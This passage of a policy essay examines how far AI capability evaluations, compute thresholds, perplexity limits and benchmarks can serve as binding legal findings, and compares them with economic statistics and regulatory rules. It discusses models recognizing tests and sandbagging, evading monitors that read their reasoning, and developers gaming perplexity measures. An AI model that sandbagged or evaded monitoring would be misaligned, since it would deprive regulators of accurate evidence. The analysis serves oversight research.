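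power = φ(difficulty − frontier capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when the difference is zero. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers have fully trained against. A question can't help rank the leading models if they all answer it correctly or all get it wrong. AI systems beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, within eighteen months of its release. If a legislature wrote a benchmark into a statute, the benchmark could easily stop working before the first court case ended.

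METR's best-known measure estimates how long a programming task can be, in human working time, before a model usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving little to show where its ability stopped. An equally uncertain estimate of India's $25.1 billion would have run from about $10 billion to $138 billion, too wide a range to determine whether India had enough.

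### From a score to a harm

A country that runs out of reserves cannot pay for its imports, so a reserves figure measures something close to the harm that the trade rule addresses. An AI test usually measures one step on the way to a harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a biological weapons test in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and evaluators compare the two groups' success rates.

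Suppose that in a trial, 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, an increase of 20 percentage points, but with groups this small the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 38 points. Even an exact figure would not give the chance of an attack. That also depends on whether would-be attackers can get the materials and complete any steps the simulation left out, which may include the one that defeats most of them in practice. Police and intelligence agencies may know something about these matters, but the evaluators who ran the trial do not.

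### What a failed test leaves open

A model may fail a test because the evaluators gave it clumsy instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to draw out a model's best performance. They can report how much elicitation they did, but they cannot show that it was enough, and a criminal with a stolen copy of the model may keep trying for longer than they did.

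The model may also recognize that it is being tested, and this evaluation awareness seems to be growing. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests the new model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Those monitors are one of the main ways to catch a model that is hiding its awareness of a test, so the two changes together are worse than either alone.

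A model that recognizes a test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This was one of thezvi's worries when Astra's scores on some biology tests fell slightly. Chance or a change in training could explain a small drop just as well, and nobody can tell the cause from the scores alone.

Anthropic's figures need similar caution. Its automated measure of misaligned behavior falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A lower score may mean that a model behaves better, or only that it recognizes more easily when it is being tested. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, warned that such evaluation awareness complicates the comparison, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026).

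### No successes in 300 runs

Statistics can put a limit on what a failed test allows, provided that the model behaves normally. Suppose evaluators ask a model to break into a network 300 times, and it never succeeds. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a result at least 5 percent of the time is:

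p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs this comes to 0.99 percent. The rule of three approximates it as 3 divided by n, which gives 1 percent. So 300 failures in a row are consistent with a model that succeeds about once in every hundred attempts. If 1,000 criminals each tried once, about ten would get in. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 30,000 runs without a success.

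The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the evaluators tried each of 10 networks 30 times, and the model either always or never breaks into a given network, the runs provide only 10 independent results. The model might then be able to break into as many as 26 percent of similar networks.

A model that recognizes tests distorts the result more. In deVadoss's analysis, a model recognizes a share d of its tests, and in those it shows the tested behavior less often, by a fraction ε. If the true rate is p, evaluators measure p × (1 − dε). If the model never shows the behavior in tests it recognizes, 300 tests that fail to elicit it are consistent with much higher true rates.

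| Share of tests the model recognizes | Highest true success rate that fits 300 failures |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row applies to a particular model, and more runs under the same conditions would not help to find out.

India's $25.1 billion in reserves exceeded the Fund's $16 billion threshold by so much that over a third of the money could have been missing without changing the finding. An AI law could try to build in a similar margin for error by allowing a success rate of up to 2 percent but requiring evaluators to show that the true rate was below 1 percent. That margin would disappear if the model recognized half of its tests and held back on them, because the measured rate would then be about half the true one.

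One remedy is to test the model during real use. deVadoss proposes that an auditor choose a random sample of a system's future tasks in advance and lock the choice with a cryptographic commitment, which hides it and prevents anyone from changing it later. After the system has done its work, the auditor reveals the sample and judges those tasks. The system cannot tell which tasks will be audited, so it cannot behave better on them. So far, only simulated data support the method. It also requires a system that is already in use, so it suits renewing a license better than approving a first release. It can also miss rare uses. If one request in a thousand concerns dangerous pathogens, a random sample of 300 requests will contain none of them about three-quarters of the time.

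### Counting computation

Because capability is hard to measure, legislators look for something easier to count, usually the computation used in training. Of the numbers in AI regulation, it is the closest to a reserves figure. It has a unit, it describes something that has already happened, and an inspector with access to the chip records could check it.

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, notes that this figure includes training after the initial stage and that many of the models used "considerably less", though a reader replied that the largest ones may well have used more. Outsiders had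 generally guessed too high, so independent estimates are a weak check on what a developer reports.

The FRONTIER Act's coverage rule is less exposed to this problem than a model-by-model rule would be, because a single run above 10^26 operations brings the developer under the act. But a company as efficient as Anthropic could keep every run just below that threshold and escape the act. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says a 10^26 threshold alone could miss capable models, and that the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. His advice is more credible than a company's views on regulation usually are, because he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

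A lower threshold would become outdated in the same way. The MIRI treaty drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in a little over two years. backslashN worries that this undermines treaties that monitor only large groups of chips, since a dangerous model might soon fit on a small one. Computation can still work as a legal trigger for closer inspection if someone has a duty to revise the threshold, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

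### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different number. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. Both are lower when the model predicts better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

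OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-3.5 at a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measures, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

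A limit based on perplexity is appealing because perplexity has tracked progress through years in which one benchmark after another stopped being useful. Such a limit could also apply before anyone knew which new abilities to test for, and it would account for efficiency gains that a computation threshold misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity directionally much better than computation because it accounts for those gains.

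But AI developers do not measure loss in a shared unit. It is as if each central bank counted its reserves in a private currency. OpenAI measured loss on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see, and Anthropic used its own data and units. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, says that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Even within OpenAI's series, thezvi notes, a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

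Kaplan's main objection would remain even with a shared dataset. Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, and IT之家 gives the figures.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
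|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argues that such a limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want. Developers could meanwhile keep improving their training methods. Lorica (2026) repeats this concern in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and Larsen and colleagues warn that the unused improvements could leak or produce a sudden jump when the limit is lifted.

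A developer could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in ordinary text, its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but to find subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to recover hidden abilities. The measurement would then depend on the auditors' skill and access, as a capability evaluation does. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a wider system if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one.

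Kaplan prefers a combination of measures, including benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working within the companies. He also suggests a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to help build the next one. The waiting period would be by far the easiest of his proposals to enforce, because inspectors would mainly need access to the company's logs to check the dates.

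### Benchmarks that disagree

Benchmarks test finished models, so they capture the gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Epoch also tested these two models and four others on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

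The index and the work tasks can rank models differently. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the same two models tied for the lead on Epoch's own tasks, with an average of 65 percent.

In November, OpenAI published figures on another test of professional work, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2. But Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, and the models used different reasoning settings, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

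All of these results could be accurate, since the tests measure different things. Hong and colleagues explain that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's own tasks are more realistic, but the October round had only eleven, too few for a precise ranking. If a law placed duties on any model above a certain level of "general capability", the choice of test could determine which company had to comply, and both companies would contest that choice on legal grounds.

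A narrower benchmark would work better. For example, a legislature worried about cyberattacks on hospitals can have evaluators test models on networks like those hospitals use, without having to decide which model is most capable overall.

### Economic figures go wrong too

This comparison may overstate the reliability of economic statistics. In 1997, when its currency was collapsing, Thailand reported more than $30 billion in reserves. That August its central bank disclosed that it had already committed about $23 billion in forward contracts, which are promises to deliver foreign currency later, so the published total was correct but seriously misleading. In 1999 the IMF introduced a reporting standard that covers such commitments. Some of the rules that AI evaluators lack were therefore written because earlier rules had failed.

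Argentina's government falsified its inflation figures after it took control of the office that compiled the price index in 2007. Official inflation soon fell far below private estimates. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet and found inflation of about 20 percent a year, while the official figure was about 8 percent. The government fined economists who published their own numbers. The IMF did not formally censure Argentina until February 2013, and it lifted the censure in 2016.

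The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2021 WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired to investigate, found that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior managers. The changes moved China from 85th to 78th in the 2018 edition. The Bank then abandoned the report.

Forecasts are even less reliable. When the IMF lent to Greece in 2010, it expected the economy to shrink by 5.5 percent between 2009 and 2012. It shrank by 17 percent, according to the Fund's 2013 review. A lender has reason to be optimistic about a program it funds, much as a developer has reason to be optimistic about the safety of its own model.

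These cases weaken the contrast between economics and AI. Because grocery prices were public, Cavallo could show that the Argentine government was understating inflation. The *Doing Business* rankings were harder to check because they depended on expert questionnaires and scoring choices, as do many AI benchmarks. The forecast for Greece resembles an estimate of the probability of an AI disaster, but it proved wrong within two years, while a wrong estimate of a rare disaster may go unnoticed for decades. It is therefore more useful to distinguish measurements by whether somebody else can repeat them than by field.

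By that test, some AI findings are more solid than most economic ones. If a model writes an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take over a computer, any competent engineer can run it on a test machine and see whether it works, without having to trust the developer, the evaluator or the model. A mathematical proof that a computer can check has the same advantage, and neither finding needs a manual or a confidence interval.

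### Which AI findings could bind, and for how long

A law can safely give the most force to findings that others can repeat. It should also give more force to a finding that a model can do something than to a finding that it cannot. The periods below are rough judgments, since they have not been tested in any law.

| Finding | Force it could bear | When it should lapse |
|---|---|---|
| The model produced a working exploit, and a second team confirmed it | The regulator must accept it as fact | When the developer shows that a fix works |
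| Training used more than a set amount of computation | Automatic inspection or reporting duties | Never for that model, but officials should review the threshold every year |
| The model scored above a set level on a fixed test | Automatic safeguards, if the regulator chose the test and the evaluator | After any major change to the model, or when the test wears out |
| The model never succeeded in a set number of runs | A minimum condition for release, open to rebuttal | After a few months, or at once if the developer changes the model or someone finds a better way to elicit the ability |
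| Perplexity crossed a set level | Closer inspection, once developers share a dataset | When the dataset or training methods change |
| Serious harm has a stated probability | A duty to respond with reasons | When new evidence arrives |
| The risk is acceptable | None, because this is a political decision | Not applicable |

A regulator may have to accept a finding that a model can write an exploit for a piece of software, but may still allow the model's release to vetted security firms, or its general release once the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

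Findings that a model lacks an ability should expire soonest, because weak testing makes them more likely. A developer that wants to release a model has no reason to pay for thorough elicitation, and a careless evaluator will record zero successes even if the model has the ability. A regulator could ask evaluators to show that their method works on a model already known to have the ability. A second team could also repeat a random share of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

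The law would also have to count attempts. Suppose a model is just dangerous enough that it should fail, but has a 5 percent chance of passing each test by luck. A developer who may try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of at least one pass. deVadoss shows that halving the permitted chance of a false pass at each attempt, starting at 2.5 percent, keeps the total chance of a false pass below 5 percent however often the developer tries. But a safe model that fails once by bad luck then faces a stricter test, so its developer may need to pay for many more runs to clear it.

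## One finding under each rule: binding force, review and override compared

A finding's effect on a government decision depends on the rule attached to it as well as on its reliability. In an invented case used here to compare the rules, a developer plans to release a new AI model on 1 May. On 1 March an assessor reports on a trial in which 400 novices attempted a simulation of the steps in making a biological weapon. Of the 200 who used the model, 60 succeeded, compared with 20 of the 200 who worked without it. The assessor concludes that the model gives novices substantial help.

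The success rate rose by 20 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true increase is probably between 12 and 28. The developer disputes the conclusion. It says the graders passed novices who had made fatal mistakes, and that the simulation left out the hardest step, obtaining the pathogen. It also thinks 20 points is too little to call "substantial", and that the model's value to vaccine research outweighs the danger.

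Suppose lawmakers had copied one of seven existing or proposed rules. Where the original rule gives the decision to some other body, the copy gives it to an AI regulator or a board of governments. Under the copy of the Task Force rule, the developer must limit the model to vetted laboratories after a finding of substantial help. Suppose also that the NSA, the assessor under the American AI Security Act, received the model on 15 February.

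| Rule | Who must act, and by when | What the developer can still argue | Who can stop a restriction | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF clause | Governments must accept the finding when they decide, but have no deadline | Whether the restriction goes further than the danger requires | Any government, if they decide by consensus | The release goes ahead |
| American drug law | The regulator must accept the science, but has no deadline | What "substantial" means, and the model's benefits | The regulator | The release goes ahead |
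| Task Force rating | The developer must restrict the model about a year later | Little, once the panel has voted | The secretary who supervises the panel | The restriction begins, ten months after the release |
| Nuclear board vote | The board must receive the report, but has no deadline for voting | Everything | A majority of the board | The release goes ahead |
| EU alert | The regulator must assess a complete alert within two weeks | Everything | The regulator | The release goes ahead |
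| FRONTIER referral | The evaluator must refer an imminent risk by 4 March, but the Secretary has no deadline | Everything | The Commerce Secretary | The release goes ahead |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA must finish by 17 March, or by 16 April if it extends the review | Whether it has followed the NSA's recommendations | The NSA | The release goes ahead once the time runs out |

Only the American AI Security Act would normally delay the release on 1 May without a further decision by someone else. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA could extend its 30-day review only once, for another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*.

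### Facts, thresholds and consequences

If a clause binds the regulator only to the facts, the developer can still argue much of its case. Under the clause copied from American drug law, the complaints about the grading and the missing step would fail, at least until the regulator formally proposed a restriction and had to hear evidence. But the regulator would still decide whether 20 points meets the legal standard of "substantial" and whether vaccine research matters more, so it could accept every number in the trial and still allow the release.

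The IMF clause leaves less to argue about because the Fund also decides what counts as a serious decline. An assessor with the same power would decide what "substantial" means. Governments could still conclude that a ban goes too far and that limiting the model to vetted laboratories would be enough. Under the copy of the Task Force rule, they would not have that choice, because the legislature fixed the consequence before anyone knew what this model could do for vaccine research.

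Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA both makes the finding and writes the recommendations that the developer must follow, so no other body has to accept either one. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He may be right, but if the NSA misread the trial, the developer would first have to persuade the agency that made the mistake.

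### Review before and after

The timing of the developer's hearing determines who is harmed by an error in the meantime. The EU's regulator normally hears the developer first, and the model can stay on sale during that time. In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue a provisional order before hearing the developer. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that asks for a hearing then has a right to see all the information the Secretary relied on, which it could use to contest the grading. The Secretary must also answer any request to lift the order within 14 days.

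For a weapons risk, it seems better to restrict first and review quickly afterward. A mistaken suspension costs the developer some weeks of sales and delays some research, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

But the FRONTIER Act can put a Secretary who acts promptly at a disadvantage. A provisional order served on 5 March lapses by 19 April, before the planned release, unless a final order has replaced it. The Secretary cannot then issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. A Secretary who needs more time to study the trial might therefore do better to wait until late April, but the developer could use the model internally until then.

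### Overrides without reasons

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give written reasons for issuing a final order, renewing it, lifting it or refusing a request to lift it. Ignoring a referral or closing an EU alert requires no explanation. In the invented case, outsiders could not tell whether an official doubted the trial or was doing the developer a favor.

The rule modeled on American drug law does somewhat better once a case is under way, because the regulator's final decision must take account of the whole hearing record, but it provides no remedy if the regulator never opens one. Governments on a nuclear-style board vote on the finding, which at least shows where each stands, but they don't have to justify their votes, and a majority can keep postponing the question.

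Control over appointments is harder to see than any of this. Under the rule modeled on the Task Force, the secretary has a year before the rating takes effect, and could use that time to replace the members who voted for "substantial" and ask the new panel to look again. A duty to publish reasons for an override would not expose this, because the secretary would not have formally overridden a rating. A year is also far too long to wait when the danger is a biological weapon. Lawmakers should still keep some delay, because the Supreme Court upheld the Task Force partly on the ground that the secretary can review a rating before it takes effect, but two weeks would probably be enough.

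In the EU copy, the Commission could decline to reappoint troublesome experts when their two-year terms end. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses its evaluator. Dismissing the evaluator would not undo a referral the Secretary has already received, but the bill itself does not stop the developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator next time.

### Expiry and renewal

Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, while an evaluator's favorable report can remain valid for six months. The report should have the shorter period, because evidence that a model gives no help goes out of date sooner than evidence that it does.

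Short orders are useful because officials may leave a restriction in place if nothing makes them review it. deVadoss identifies one reason, which is that any measure that counts only an AI system's failures favors withdrawing a system that fails more often than its replacement, however much the replacement costs. Suppose scientists make errors in 5 percent of tasks with the model and 2 percent without it. Withdrawing the model prevents three errors per 100 tasks, but is worthwhile only if the extra work costs less than those errors would. An agency that Congress judges by its count of AI incidents has little reason to consider the extra work.

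In deVadoss's own proposal, a certificate has an expiry date and specifies the arrangement that takes over then. For the invented model, that arrangement might limit access to vetted laboratories. If the certificate lapsed, the regulator would not have to choose in a hurry between a full release and a ban.

### When time runs out

Six of the seven rules allow the release if the deciding body does nothing, and the Task Force copy restricts the model only after people have used it for ten months. Under the American AI Security Act, a short queue could let a model through before its review is finished. Suppose three developers submit models on the same day, and the NSA has one team that needs 25 days per model. The team would finish the first on day 25, the second on day 50 and the third on day 75, which is 15 days after the extended deadline. By then the third developer may already have released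 its model.

The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a blueprint that has the same weakness and another. The blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release, but CAISI could not block a release even if it finished the evaluation in time.

Lawmakers could keep the deadline but make the default depend on what the evaluators have found by then. The release would go ahead if they had found nothing alarming, but would wait if the partial results looked like the 60 successes against 20. The House Energy and Commerce Committee received both American bills, according to MeriTalk and Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its members could combine them so that the Secretary could hold a model for a few more weeks when the NSA ran late.

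### A mistaken all-clear

Now suppose the same invented model recognizes nine in ten of its trial sessions as tests and gives no useful help in them. About 24 of the 200 novices who use it would succeed, compared with 20 of those who don't, a difference chance could easily produce. An honest assessor reports no substantial help, and the developer releases the model on 1 May. In June a second team, working through ordinary user accounts, finds the help the trial missed.

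Some of the clauses that gave the alarm the most force now make the mistaken all-clear hard to correct. Under the IMF copy, governments must accept the all-clear until the assessor changes it. Under the copy of American drug law, the government cannot impose controls if the assessor advises against them. Drug law has an emergency power, but it excludes FDA-approved drugs, so a faithful copy might exclude any model the assessor had passed. Under the Task Force copy, only a new vote can trigger the restriction, and the panel may not be meeting.

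The American AI Security Act requires a review before a model's first release and before the release of a substantially modified version. The evidence from June would not by itself trigger another NSA review, so the next one might have to wait until the developer changed the model.

The rules that give a finding of danger less binding force also make it easier to correct a mistaken finding of safety. The European Commission and the Commerce Secretary can act without waiting for the original assessor to revise its finding, and the Under Secretary can demand a new assessment at any time.

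Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must also report once it determines that its all-clear no longer holds. But it has a reason to delay that determination, because the bill's defense against license revocation does not cover a failure in the evaluator's own assessment. Congress could fix this by protecting evaluators that promptly correct an honest mistake.

Nuclear inspectors can report that they are unable to verify a country's program, as they did with Iran's, instead of having to pass or fail it. The same option would be useful to an assessor who suspected the model had recognized that it was being tested, because a board of governments could act on the doubt. The Task Force also has a grade for insufficient evidence, but it has the same effect on private insurers as a finding of little benefit, so an AI law that copied it would allow the model to proceed.

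An all-clear can also be wrong because it averages over too many uses. Suppose a regulator clears any model that gives harmful answers to fewer than 2 percent of requests, and a model gives them to 1 percent of ordinary requests and 30 percent of requests about pathogens. By deVadoss's formula, the average stays below the limit if pathogen requests make up less than (2 − 1) ÷ (30 − 1), or about 3.4 percent, of the total. A regulator worried about weapons would have to set a separate limit for pathogen requests and pay for enough tests of them.

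Lawmakers could require the regulator to act on an alarm but always allow it to re-examine an all-clear. This would produce more false alarms. If five assessors test a harmless model, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly raising an alarm, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one does. Requiring an independent second trial to confirm an alarm before it binds would cut the chance of a binding false alarm to about 1 percent. But repeating the trial would probably not correct the mistaken all-clear, because the model would recognize most of the new sessions as tests too.
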